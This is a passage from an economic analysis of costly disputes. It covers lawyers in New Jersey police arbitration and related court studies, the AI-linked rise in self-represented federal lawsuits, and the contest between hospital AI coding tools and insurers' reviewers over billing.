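It took years for both sides to hire lawyers routinely. In 1978, the first year, both had lawyers in 30 percent of cases. The average was 44 percent for 1978 to 1983, 51 percent for the next six years and 67 percent for the last six. By the end, roughly 90 percent of unions and of towns had a lawyer. The towns were slower to start. Over the whole period, unions had lawyers in 83 percent of cases and towns in 62 percent, which may be why the towns won only 39 percent overall. The towns may have learned from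 experience, since those that had never been to arbitration hired a lawyer 57 percent of the time and those on their fifth case or later did so 68 percent of the time. Ashenfelter and colleagues also consider that the towns may have held back in the hope that the unions would do the same.

### Dismissals, small claims and custody

Ashenfelter and colleagues found a similar pattern in three earlier studies. Block and Stieber studied 755 arbitrations over dismissed workers, Adler and colleagues looked at civil claims that Pittsburgh courts sent to arbitration, and Mnookin and colleagues followed divorcing parents in two California counties.

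| Dispute | Outcome | Neither side has a lawyer | Only the union, plaintiff or mother | Only the employer, defendant or father | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissals, 1979–1982 | Union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Pittsburgh civil claims | Share of the claim awarded | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| California custody, 1984–1985 | Mother gets physical custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

Lawyers' effect on the dismissal cases doesn't seem to depend only on getting a sympathetic arbitrator appointed. Many of the disputes went to the same arbitrators, and lawyers still made a difference after Block and Stieber allowed for who was deciding. A lawyer raised the union's chance of winning by 18 percentage points when the employer had no lawyer. If a unionised job is worth $25,000 more to the worker over the years than the alternative, the lawyer's help is worth about $4,500.

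The Pittsburgh figures fit the prisoner's dilemma less closely, because the plaintiff has no reason to hire a lawyer first. If the lawyer takes the traditional third of the award, a plaintiff facing a defendant with no lawyer keeps 55 percent of the claim, slightly less than the 60 percent a plaintiff gets alone. The defendant does have a reason to hire first, because a lawyer cuts the expected award from 60 percent of the claim to 24. Once the defendant has hired, the plaintiff does better with a lawyer (43 percent after the fee) than without (24 percent). Both sides end up with lawyers, and both are worse off than if neither had hired, since the plaintiff keeps 43 percent instead of 60 and the defendant pays 65 percent plus a fee instead of 60.

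The custody figures are the weakest evidence. Nearly all the mothers wanted custody, but it isn't clear how many fathers did, and the fathers who hired lawyers may simply have been the ones who wanted it. The mother's share also falls from 75 percent with no lawyers to 65 percent with two, so the lawyers' work may not have cancelled out.

### How much the figures prove

These lawyers were not assigned at random, so if lawyers turn away weak cases, clients with lawyers will win more often even if the lawyers add nothing. This is a serious problem for dismissals and custody, where the important facts are already in the past. It matters less for pay, because a lawyer with a weak case can persuade the client to make a more reasonable offer. Ashenfelter and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers offered lawyers at random to tenants and to juveniles accused of offences, and those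 who got the offer did better. These experiments support the claim that a lawyer helps the side that has one, but testing whether two lawyers cancel out would require assigning them at random to both sides.

The evidence that the lawyers' work cancels out is also imprecise. Only 61 of the 814 cases had no lawyer on either side, so the margin of error on the difference between 41 and 45 percent is about 13 percentage points either way. The lawyers could have shifted the balance between towns and unions by ten points without the test detecting it.

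The lawyers may also have had benefits that win rates don't measure. People in a dispute tend to be too optimistic about what an arbitrator will give them, and a lawyer can lower their expectations. In the first six years the gap between the two final offers was mostly between two and three percentage points, and by 1984 it had fallen to 1.5. From 1978 to 1983, the gap was about 0.6 points smaller when the town had a lawyer. This effect disappeared after 1983, and the unions' lawyers had no detectable effect in either period. It seems that the towns' lawyers taught their clients what arbitrators would accept, and that once everyone knew, the lawyers mainly offset each other. However, the data cover only disputes that reached a decision, so they exclude any case where a lawyer persuaded both sides to settle beforehand.

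A dispute over a pay rise alone is also unusually simple, because whatever one side gains the other loses. When a dispute covers several issues, lawyers may find a trade that suits both sides. For example, officers might accept a smaller rise in return for fewer night shifts, if the town could arrange those cheaply. Ashenfelter and colleagues accept that lawyers could increase the combined benefit to both sides in this way. They add that outcomes are probably less erratic when both sides have lawyers, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk.

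The paper ends with Gordon Tullock's preference for the courts of continental Europe, where the judge leads the inquiry. He thought that opposing lawyers lead both sides to spend too much. Dewatripont and Tirole, by contrast, defend the use of advocates, since two people who are each paid to win may find more evidence than one neutral investigator. The New Jersey data show who won but not whether the better case won, so they can't settle the disagreement.

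### Why the two sides did not agree to do without

A town and its police union deal with each other for decades, so one might expect them to reach a truce. Game theory supports this up to a point. Suppose each side promises to do without a lawyer for as long as the other does, and to hire one in every later dispute if the other ever breaks the truce. Breaking it brings a − x once and then costs x in each dispute after that. Let δ, a number between zero and one, be the weight each side gives to the next dispute compared with the present one. The truce holds if

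a − x ≤ x · δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − x/a

If a is $20,000 and x is $5,000, δ must be at least 0.75, which seems achievable. But the gain from a lawyer grows with the size of the force, while the fee may hardly change. For a force ten times as large, with a at $200,000, δ must be at least 0.975. If the next dispute is two years away and the parties discount the future by 5 percent a year, δ is only about 0.9, even if they are certain to meet again. The truce then fails because a single win is worth far more than all the fees the truce would save.

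Cheaper lawyers make the truce harder to keep. If an AI tool cut the fee from $5,000 to $2,500 without changing what a lawyer wins, the required δ would rise from 0.75 to 0.875, because breaking the truce would bring in more and the punishment would be smaller. The waste would also be smaller, though, because both sides would pay half as much.

In laboratory versions of the game, players often cooperate, and they cooperate more as they gain experience. In New Jersey, lawyers became more common over time, even though about 60 percent of the cases involved parties that had been to arbitration before.

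Some employers and unions solve the problem by agreeing in their contract to send certain grievances to "expedited arbitration", which usually bans lawyers and sets no precedent. The lack of precedent probably makes the ban easier to accept, because a side has less reason to want a lawyer when the result affects only one case. Strangers can't make such an agreement before an accident, because neither knows who the other will be.

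### More people are suing without a lawyer

Most people with a grievance never had the choice New Jersey's unions had of whether to hire a lawyer, because a lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth. NCSC's *GenAI revolutionizing court filings* gives the example of an Arkansas homeowner who paid a contractor $25,000 for a bathroom he never built. She describes the problem to a chatbot in a few sentences and gets back a decent petition she can file after small changes.

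In US federal courts, many more people now file without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was about 11 percent for almost twenty years. It was 11.4 percent in the 2023 fiscal year, then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of such cases reached 41,490, compared with an average of 23,210 before 2023. Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs, while the number of defendants without a lawyer fell slightly. The number of cases with lawyers stayed about the same, so people don't seem to be dropping their lawyers so far.

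Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted only plaintiffs and found nearly the same rise in about 2.8 million filings. ("Pro se" means representing oneself in court.) The share without a lawyer averaged 11.33 percent before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16.94 percent after, and by the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year it had reached 22.3 percent. The rise was gradual, which is consistent with people slowly taking up a new tool.

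Federal courts are harder to use than state courts, which handle nearly all of the country's cases. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports on a November 2026 Stanford study of two California counties. More than a third of the civil suits filed there in 2026, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI writing.

### Is AI the cause?

The filing figures are counts, and they are consistent across the two federal studies. The claim that AI caused the increase is an inference, and neither study presents it as proven. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without AI.

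Shah and Levy offer three kinds of indirect evidence. The growth is concentrated in civil rights, foreclosure and other types of case in which people often represented themselves before and much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. Patent cases and others that need specialist knowledge changed little. The growth is also spread across the country, with all but six states above their highest annual count from 2005 to 2022. Finally, they ran 200 complaints from each year through an AI detector called Pangram. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, then 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers, so it shows that AI writing has spread through the courts but not how many self-represented people use it.

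Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship and politics could explain the increase as well as AI can. American households have more debt and are falling behind on it. Federal agencies have also cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which leaves people to bring their own cases. According to the response, the share without a lawyer also rose from 10 to 14 percent between 2008 and 2012, whereas Shah and Levy describe it as stable through that recession.

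Debt alone doesn't explain the figures well. People who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, so debt should have produced more defendants without lawyers, but federal courts had fewer. Most debt cases go to state courts, though, where the pattern may differ. The decline in federal enforcement fits better, because it would lead more people to sue, and the largest jump came in 2025. But it can't explain why the share was already rising in 2024.

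Another objection in the response is that AI detectors are unreliable, partly because nobody had tested Pangram on legal documents. Shah and Levy's sample largely answers this, because the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, which almost certainly contain no AI writing. Pangram could still miss AI text that someone has edited, in which case the true share of complaints with AI writing is higher than measured. No detector can show whether the person would have sued without AI.

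The clearest example of AI bringing people to court is in Vermont. Self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024, nearly all from immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration agency to decide a delayed application. They had found instructions online, including a guide that recommended having Microsoft's Copilot draft the document and then paying a freelance lawyer $150 to polish it. Their complaint was real, since some had waited two years or more. But if the agency can decide only so many applications a year, a court order moves one applicant up the queue by moving others back, and the queue is just as long after everyone sues.

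### What the extra documents achieve

So far there is no sign in court that a party wins more often when its costs fall, as it does in the standard contest model. Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented people in civil rights cases and a mixed category of claims under other federal statutes. He scored each for three features of AI writing: sentences of even length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints not written on a court form, the share scoring above his threshold was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before.

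The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 in the others. But courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest. Cases with flagged complaints were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8 against 39 percent). Among the few cases with a clear winner, plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4 percent and the others 8.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

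This doesn't mean that AI makes a given case weaker, since people may be using it to bring weak cases they would otherwise have dropped, perhaps because a chatbot's replies were too agreeable. Some of the flagged plaintiffs may not have used AI, because some complaints written before ChatGPT existed also scored above the threshold. Many recent cases are also still open, and weak cases are more likely to end early.

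Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes overall. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before ChatGPT and 63 percent afterwards, while settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent. The two findings are compatible because flagged complaints made up only about a sixth of Cohen-Sasson's finished cases. A dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among them would raise the overall rate by little more than one point.

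If the odds stay about the same while the number of cases nearly doubles, more people get something. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900. The added cases are the main difference from New Jersey, where both sides would have been in front of the arbitrator with or without lawyers. A homeowner who can now sue her contractor isn't cancelling out anyone's work, because without the chatbot there would have been no case. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard can matter to people even if they lose.

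Access has widened less for the poorest than for others. The share of self-represented plaintiffs whose filing fee the court waived fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. However, the flagged complaints came more often from people who had not appeared in the sample before (79.4 against 70.2 percent), so the growth doesn't come only from a few habitual litigants filing more.

### Who pays when filing is cheap

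New Jersey's towns and unions paid for their own lawyers, so most of the waste fell on those who chose to hire them. A lawsuit also burdens people who had no say in it. The plaintiff can write a complaint in an evening, but the defendant has to answer it or risk losing by default, and the court has to read it.

The burden on courts can be measured by entries in the docket, the official list of everything filed or ordered in a case. By the second quarter of 2025, according to Shah and Levy, self-represented cases were producing 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Most of the increase came from the larger number of cases, though entries per case also rose by 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3. The cases did not take longer to finish, so the courts have coped so far, but Congress sets the number of federal judges and has added few since 1990.

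Docket entries also rose by 23 percent in cases where both sides had lawyers. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race, in which each side files more because the other does. Their figures are consistent with an arms race but don't show that either side is responding to the other. Lawyers may be filing more simply because AI has made it easy, and docket entries also include the court's own orders and scheduling notices.

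A few plaintiffs cause a great deal of work. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes one whose case Judge Patrick Schiltz had already dismissed. The man then submitted a new complaint, written with ChatGPT and Claude, and 50 further filings. Court staff had to read and catalogue every one before Schiltz dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling. Chatbots also invent precedents, and someone has to look up each one to find that it doesn't exist. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports over 1,000 filings with made-up citations, some of them submitted by lawyers.

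There is less data on defendants. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), lawyers for mortgage companies describe a wave of self-represented suits with fabricated citations and arguments that courts rejected long ago. Even a hopeless suit can make money for the plaintiff, because a company that would have to spend $10,000 to defeat it saves money by settling for $6,000. Some of the additional settlements may be of this kind, and others may be fair payment for real harm, but the court statistics don't distinguish between them.

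In this situation, AI on the defendant's side would reduce the waste. If it cut the cost of defeating the claim to $3,000, the company would no longer settle for $6,000, and fewer people would bring hopeless suits. In New Jersey, by contrast, a cheaper lawyer for the second side only restores the balance. Shah and Levy think that government agencies will find it hardest to keep up, and many of the fastest-growing types of case are against the government.

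Companies can use the same tools to sue individuals. Georgetown Law objects to calling self-represented people a burden when a handful of companies file most of the predatory debt suits, often expecting to win because the defendant won't reply. Low-cost help with writing a reply could completely change the result for these defendants, much as the first lawyer did for a Pittsburgh defendant.

Judges have begun to block filings from the worst offenders. Schiltz ordered that any further filings from the man with the 50 documents be shredded. In November 2026 a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing on his own behalf in his case after he had allegedly flooded the trial court with documents, many of them written with AI (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). Each order stops only one person, and only after the court has read that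 person's earlier filings.

The alternative is to reduce the work of judging too. Federal guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI, but *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that more than 60 percent of them have used AI at least once. The Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford researchers on tools for its busiest kinds of case. Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* describes one that would check creditors' requests for default judgments in debt cases. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes others that would look for errors in eviction cases and connect tenants who have no lawyer with legal help. The researchers plan to test the eviction tools in real-world trials, which could provide the comparison group that the federal studies lack.

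## Hospital billing staff, insurers' reviewers and the AI tools of both

Hospitals in the United States employ coders, who turn medical records into bills, and other staff who write appeals when a health insurer refuses to pay. Insurers employ reviewers to check what hospitals send them. Much of this work cancels out, like that of the opposing lawyers in New Jersey. But reviewers can also produce a real saving by stopping hospitals from providing care that patients don't need.

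### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Insurers usually pay a hospital a fixed price for an inpatient stay. The price depends on the stay's *diagnosis-related group* (DRG), a category that reflects the patient's main illness and any procedures. Many categories have two or three price levels. Heart failure, for example, has a basic level, a higher one for patients with a complication, and the highest for those with a major complication, because sicker patients usually need more care. Coders therefore search the record for secondary diagnoses, conditions other than the main reason for the stay.

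Suppose an insurer pays $10,000 for a birth without complications and $12,000 for one with a complication. A hospital coder notices in the lab results that the mother was anaemic after losing blood, and adds the diagnosis to the bill. The hospital earns another $2,000 for a few minutes' work. The insurer's reviewer can win the $2,000 back by showing that the anaemia was too mild to count. The mother has already gone home, so neither of them affects her treatment.

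Doctors bill office visits in a similar way, at levels that rise with the complexity of the visit, up to level 5.

Insurers can object before or after treatment. For many services they require *prior authorisation*, meaning the doctor or hospital must get approval in advance. After treatment, they can refuse the bill or pay it at a lower level than the hospital claimed (*downcoding*).

### What the disputes cost

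Figures for administration as a whole are easy to find, but the two given here don't separate out the staff who argue with the other side. The average hospital spent $29 million on administration in 2010, out of total costs of $199 million, according to the accounts that Shi used for *Monitoring for Waste* (2023). *Administrative AI* (2026), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), cites an estimate that administrative complexity wastes $266 billion a year nationwide.

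Each round of submission and review for prior authorisation costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider (the doctor or hospital) $20 to $30, according to PHTI. The research organisation KFF counted nearly 53 million decisions in 2024 in Medicare Advantage alone. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the government pays to cover people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. If each decision took one round, insurers and providers together spent $3.2 billion to $4.2 billion on them.

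That money may be well spent, since prior authorisation reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent. But the insurer decides when to require it and pays only part of the cost of each review. Suppose reviewing a request for a $1,500 scan costs the insurer $45 and the provider $25. The insurer gains if reviews prevent at least one scan in 33. When the provider's costs are included, reviews have to prevent at least one in 21 to be worthwhile, assuming the patients didn't need those scans.

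Insurers initially refuse about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, 12 percent of refusals are appealed, and 82 percent of those appeals succeed. At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 100 refusals and 12 appeals, about ten of them successful, leaving 88 refusals unchallenged. People probably appeal the clearest mistakes, so fewer than 82 percent of all refusals may be wrong. But some of the 88 surely are, and those patients may go without care they need.

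### What Medicare's auditors achieved

The best evidence that reviewers can prevent waste comes from Medicare. It pays hospitals a fixed price for a stay of almost any length, so short stays were very profitable, with a payment-to-cost ratio twice that of longer stays. In 2011 Medicare allowed four private auditing firms to check whether patients had needed to be in hospital. Each firm covered its own group of states and kept 9 to 12.5 percent of the money it recovered. An algorithm flagged suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical coder then usually read the patient's records. In 2011 the reviewers found an overpayment in 37 percent of cases, an underpayment in 6 percent and nothing wrong in the rest.

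The auditors chose the claims most likely to contain errors, so simply comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would be misleading. Shi instead compared 510 hospitals on opposite sides of the borders between audit regions. One hospital in Oklahoma, for example, had 1.44 percent of its admissions audited in 2011, while hospitals within a hundred miles of it in Kansas averaged 5.42 percent. To rule out that a hospital's own conduct had attracted the auditors, Shi predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rates of other hospitals in its state.

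Before 2011, neighbouring hospitals followed similar trends. By 2012, each additional percentage point of admissions audited had reduced a hospital's admissions by 1.9 percent and its stays of two days or less by 4.6 percent. Admissions did not rebound when Medicare cut back the audits in 2014 and 2015 after hospitals complained.

For one additional percentage point of audits, the figures per hospital up to 2015 were:

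| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Medicare's payments to auditors | $88,000 |
| Hospital's spending on compliance | $455,000 |
| Medicare's savings | $2,080,000 |

Medicare therefore saved about $24 for each dollar it paid the auditors. Of these savings, 89 percent came from admissions that hospitals no longer made and 11 percent from money the auditors recovered. Medicare would have saved $29 per dollar if it had kept everything the auditors demanded, but it offered to return part of the money to hospitals that dropped their appeals. Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved.

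Most of the hospitals' spending came in 2011, when administrative costs rose by 1.5 percent for each percentage point increase in the audit rate. Costs then fell back, although the audits continued. Many hospitals bought software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's rules while the doctor is deciding whether to admit the patient. If hospitals had mainly been paying people to fight individual audits, the costs should have lasted.

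To find out whether patients suffered, Shi used a rule that Medicare introduced in 2013. If a patient's time in hospital spanned two midnights, auditors could no longer question whether the stay was necessary. Someone who arrived at the emergency department at 1 a.m. was less likely to reach a second midnight than someone who arrived at 11 p.m., and was therefore more likely to face an audit. Florida hospitals responded by admitting slightly fewer of the patients who came after midnight. Among moderately ill patients, admissions fell by as much as 25 percent. These patients were no more likely than before to return to a hospital within 30 days, but the Florida records don't include deaths, so they can't show whether more patients died.

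Medicare's savings overstate what the country saved. Hospitals kept many of the Florida patients under observation instead of admitting them, and those patients still needed beds and nurses. Part of the money hospitals lost had been profit. But the auditors and the hospitals' compliance together cost about a quarter of what Medicare saved, so the audits were worthwhile overall if the avoided admissions would have used resources worth more than that.

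Unlike New Jersey's opposing lawyers, Medicare's auditors did more than cancel out the other side's work, because they changed what hospitals did, mostly in cases no auditor read. Shi also found that audited hospitals listed fewer diagnoses per patient, even though the patients they still admitted were presumably sicker. This suggests the auditors discouraged *upcoding*, the practice of adding doubtful diagnoses to raise a bill.

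### Software that finds more diagnoses

Hospitals now use two main kinds of AI for billing. One, often called ambient listening or an AI scribe, turns the conversation between doctor and patient into notes. The other reads notes and lab results and proposes diagnoses to add to the bill. In a survey of 43 non-profit health systems in autumn 2024, 60 percent were testing or using the first kind and 45 percent the second.

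The appeal of AI scribes and coding software is mostly financial. PHTI reports that one health system earned an extra $1,004 a month per provider after introducing an AI scribe, because more visits qualified for billing levels 4 and 5. A separate study found that scribes save a doctor only about two hours a year. One seller of coding software advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent.

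In March 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of insurers that cover one in three Americans, published an analysis of what this might be costing them. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) looked at claims from April 2022 to March 2025, concentrating on anaemia after childbirth, which can result from heavy bleeding and which doctors often treat with a blood transfusion. They called a hospital high-growth if the share of its maternity patients with this diagnosis had risen by at least 30 percent.

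| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-growth hospitals: anaemia on the bill | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| High-growth hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia on the bill | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

At the high-growth hospitals, the share of patients with the diagnosis tripled, while the share who had a transfusion rose by half. There was about one additional transfusion for every twenty additional diagnoses, so it seems unlikely that so many more mothers were bleeding heavily.

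However, these hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so they may have been missing real cases. Catching up would have taken them to about 8 percent, which accounts for about half of the increase. The other half took them well past their peers, but even this doesn't prove that the added diagnoses were false. *Payer study* (2026), from HFMA, the professional body for hospital finance staff, quotes HFMA analyst Shawn Stack, who points out that doctors treat many cases with iron or simply monitor them. A patient who had no transfusion may therefore still have been anaemic.

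Checking medical records is a better test, and one Blue Cross plan did so at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen especially steeply, from 2.9 percent of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. The plan and its own obstetrician found that fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met established clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, fewer than 5 percent of the system's maternity patients had the condition. This is the strongest evidence of upcoding in the analysis, but it comes from one extreme case, and the insurer itself decided which diagnoses met the criteria.

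### How the national estimates were built

To estimate the cost of the change, Wennberg and colleagues calculated what insurers would have paid if the proportion of complex cases had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients and the insurer pays $10,000 for a simple case and $15,000 for a complex one. If the complex share rises from 47 to 60 percent, the insurer pays an extra $5,000 for each of 130 patients, or $650,000. The calculation excludes the effect of price increases, but by itself it can't show whether the 130 patients were sicker or the hospital had only described their conditions more fully.

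The anaemia diagnosis alone added $22 million in costs. Across all inpatient care, the insurers' costs per member rose about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024, and Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of that rise to more intensive coding.

BCBSA then estimated that AI-assisted coding might be adding $663 million nationwide for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* describes the method only in outline. The researchers began with hospitals that had publicly announced their use of AI, or whose software suppliers had announced it. At one of these hospitals, the measure of patients' complexity rose by 6.7 percent after the announcement, compared with 0.9 percent at other hospitals in the state. The researchers then searched the country for hospitals with similar billing patterns.

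A hospital can count towards the AI total because its bills rose, whether or not it used AI. Insurance claims don't record whether software chose the codes, and DHInsights notes that the research doesn't identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used. The national figures are therefore better read as the cost of a billing pattern that AI may explain than as a measure of AI's effect.

In September 2026 BCBSA produced a new estimate of $942 million over two years, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. It covers only the federation's own plans, so it isn't an update of the national figures. It comes to roughly $4 a year for each person the plans insure. About 70 percent came from secondary diagnoses that moved patients to a higher price level, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI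 Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). Such a diagnosis may rest on a single lab value, which software can easily find.

BCBSA's own staff are more cautious than the headline figure suggests. Luke Chalker, who runs its data science, told CNBC that several factors contribute and that AI is "playing a role". Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, allowed that there might be "an element of correct coding" but thought technology-assisted upcoding more likely.

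### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association calls the accusations unsubstantiated. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the association argues that hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common and simpler cases have moved to outpatient care. It adds that AI makes records more accurate and that changes in the coding rules have affected the figures.

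Federal inspectors found that hospitals were reporting more complex patients in Medicare bills from 2014 to 2019, well before they had these tools, so AI can't be the only cause. The AHA's main statistic is a 5 percent rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is based on the same billing categories that are in dispute, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients' health hadn't changed. An ageing population also can't explain why anaemia after childbirth tripled at some hospitals and barely rose at others.

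Trilliant Health, a research company, studied six health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes and found that their visits had shifted towards higher billing levels. Trilliant considered fraud unlikely, HFMA reports, because it would have required some kind of conspiracy across unrelated organisations. Fuller records are a more convincing explanation. Doctors may have billed too little before because their notes were incomplete or because they feared prosecution.

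A diagnosis can also be correct and still not justify a higher payment. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but some don't affect the patient's care. The higher payment is supposed to cover additional treatment, so if a mild anaemia needs none, the insurer pays more for the same care.

The AHA also accuses insurers of doing the same thing. The government pays a Medicare Advantage plan more if its members are sicker, so the insurer gains by adding diagnoses. In 2025 a commission that advises Congress reported that upcoding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. This suggests that whoever benefits from a longer list of diagnoses will tend to produce one, though it doesn't show that the hospitals' bills are right. Both associations represent members with a great deal of money at stake, so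 neither is a neutral source on the size of the problem.

### Cheaper disputes, and more of them

Insurers have adopted AI at least as eagerly. In a 2024 survey of large health insurers, 37 percent used it for prior authorisation and 44 percent for deciding claims (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*). Providers can use AI to fill in the request, explain why the patient needs the treatment and write the appeal if the insurer refuses.

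In January 2026 PHTI brought together senior people from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies to discuss the results. PHTI concluded that AI may lower the cost of handling requests for a single organisation but has not lowered costs for the system as a whole. Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated systems repeatedly exchange messages about the same request. One provider complained that bots never stop sending questions, so the queue of requests to review keeps growing.

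This evidence comes from participants' remarks at a closed meeting, and PHTI didn't measure the number of exchanges. But it fits the standard contest model, in which cheaper effort leads to more effort and leaves total spending unchanged. If AI cut the cost of a round from $70 to $35 but the average request took two rounds instead of one, the two sides would still spend $70 per request. Straightforward requests could still become cheaper, since the two sides have nothing to argue about.

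Some of the additional disputes may be worth having. Few patients and doctors appeal refusals, so cheaper appeals could correct many mistakes, much as chatbots let people bring claims that would not have justified a lawyer's fee. Insurers might also refuse fewer valid requests if they expected an appeal each time. Mello and colleagues warn that the opposite could happen if providers decide when to appeal using tools that predict success from an insurer's past decisions. An insurer that always refuses would then face fewer appeals and have a reason to keep refusing.

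Human review is meant to prevent wrongful refusals. Chalker told CNBC that at Blue Cross plans a qualified clinician always reviews any refusal made on clinical grounds. Mello and colleagues worry that such reviews can be superficial, especially if the reviewer sees only an AI-written summary. They also say there is little evidence on how well these tools work, so it isn't yet possible to tell whether AI has made insurers' decisions better or worse.

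### How blanket cuts hurt hospitals without AI

Insurers have also responded to higher bills by paying less. According to PHTI, some use algorithms to find unusually expensive visits and automatically lower the payment, and some compare each doctor's bills with those of colleagues who have similar patients. The AHA objects that insurers often do this without reading the medical record, which forces the hospital to appeal. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after providers opposed them and state regulators scrutinized them.

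If an insurer makes cuts across the board, a hospital that never bought the software loses money because others did. Suppose two hospitals each receive $100 million a year from the same insurer. A coding tool costs $1 million and adds 5 percent to a hospital's bills, in line with the advertised return of five to one. The insurer then reduces all payments by the same percentage until its total is back at $200 million. A hospital's income after paying for the tool is:

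| | Other hospital has no tool | Other hospital has the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital has no tool | $100.0 million | $97.6 million |
| Hospital has the tool | $101.4 million | $99.0 million |

The two hospitals are in a prisoner's dilemma with each other as well as a dispute with the insurer. If both buy the tool, each ends up $1 million worse off than if neither had. PHTI warns that blanket cuts would most hurt the hospitals without these tools, which are disproportionately small, rural and independent.

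### Money transferred and resources used up

The largest figures in this dispute are mostly transfers, not the cost of the arms race. When a hospital adds a diagnosis and receives another $2,000 for the same care, the insurer has $2,000 less, and the country as a whole hasn't yet gained or lost anything. The $942 million is mainly money of this kind. Patients who owe a percentage of the bill still pay more immediately, and premiums rise later.

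That cost is the labour and technology both sides use to fight over the transfer. If hospitals had earned five dollars for every dollar they spent on software, they would have spent about $190 million to obtain the $942 million. Insurers' spending on checking and disputing the bills would add to that. No one has measured either amount, so the $190 million only illustrates how far the two kinds of cost can differ.

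The companies' own forecasts also combine savings in labor with money gained at the other side's expense. UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA expects to save about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. Processing the same claims in fewer hours frees people to do something else, but getting more money out of the other side only shifts the loss to that side.

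Billing disputes can also affect health. Fuller notes may help the next doctor, but a diagnosis that software has added to increase a payment can become part of the patient's permanent record and may mislead that doctor.

### Common rules, instant approval and lower prices

Billing staff and insurers' reviewers argue so much partly because every insurer has its own rules. Four large insurers require prior authorisation for more than 5,000 procedures, but all four require it for only 3 percent of these. To make the process easier, a 2024 federal rule requires Medicare Advantage plans and several other kinds of publicly regulated insurance to let providers look up the requirements, submit requests and receive decisions electronically by January 1, 2027. These plans must also answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days. More than 50 insurers have promised to go further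 and, by 2027, answer at least 80 percent of complete electronic requests immediately.

These measures should reduce the work caused by missing forms and faxes. But they don't require insurers to agree on which treatments are necessary, and disagreement about that causes the most expensive disputes. Participants in PHTI's workshop thought that common medical criteria would require a fundamental change in how insurers work.

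With instant approval, software compares the request with the insurer's rules while the patient is still in the room. If a doctor asks for 18 sessions of physical therapy and the guidelines support 12, the software can offer to approve 12 at once and explain what the doctor must show to get the rest. Optum, a UnitedHealth company, reported that a narrow pilot with the Cleveland Clinic cut appeals by 88 percent and refusals for missing information by 68 percent, though these figures are Optum's own. This use of AI differs from the others because both sides work from the same information at the same time, and neither gains by sending another message.

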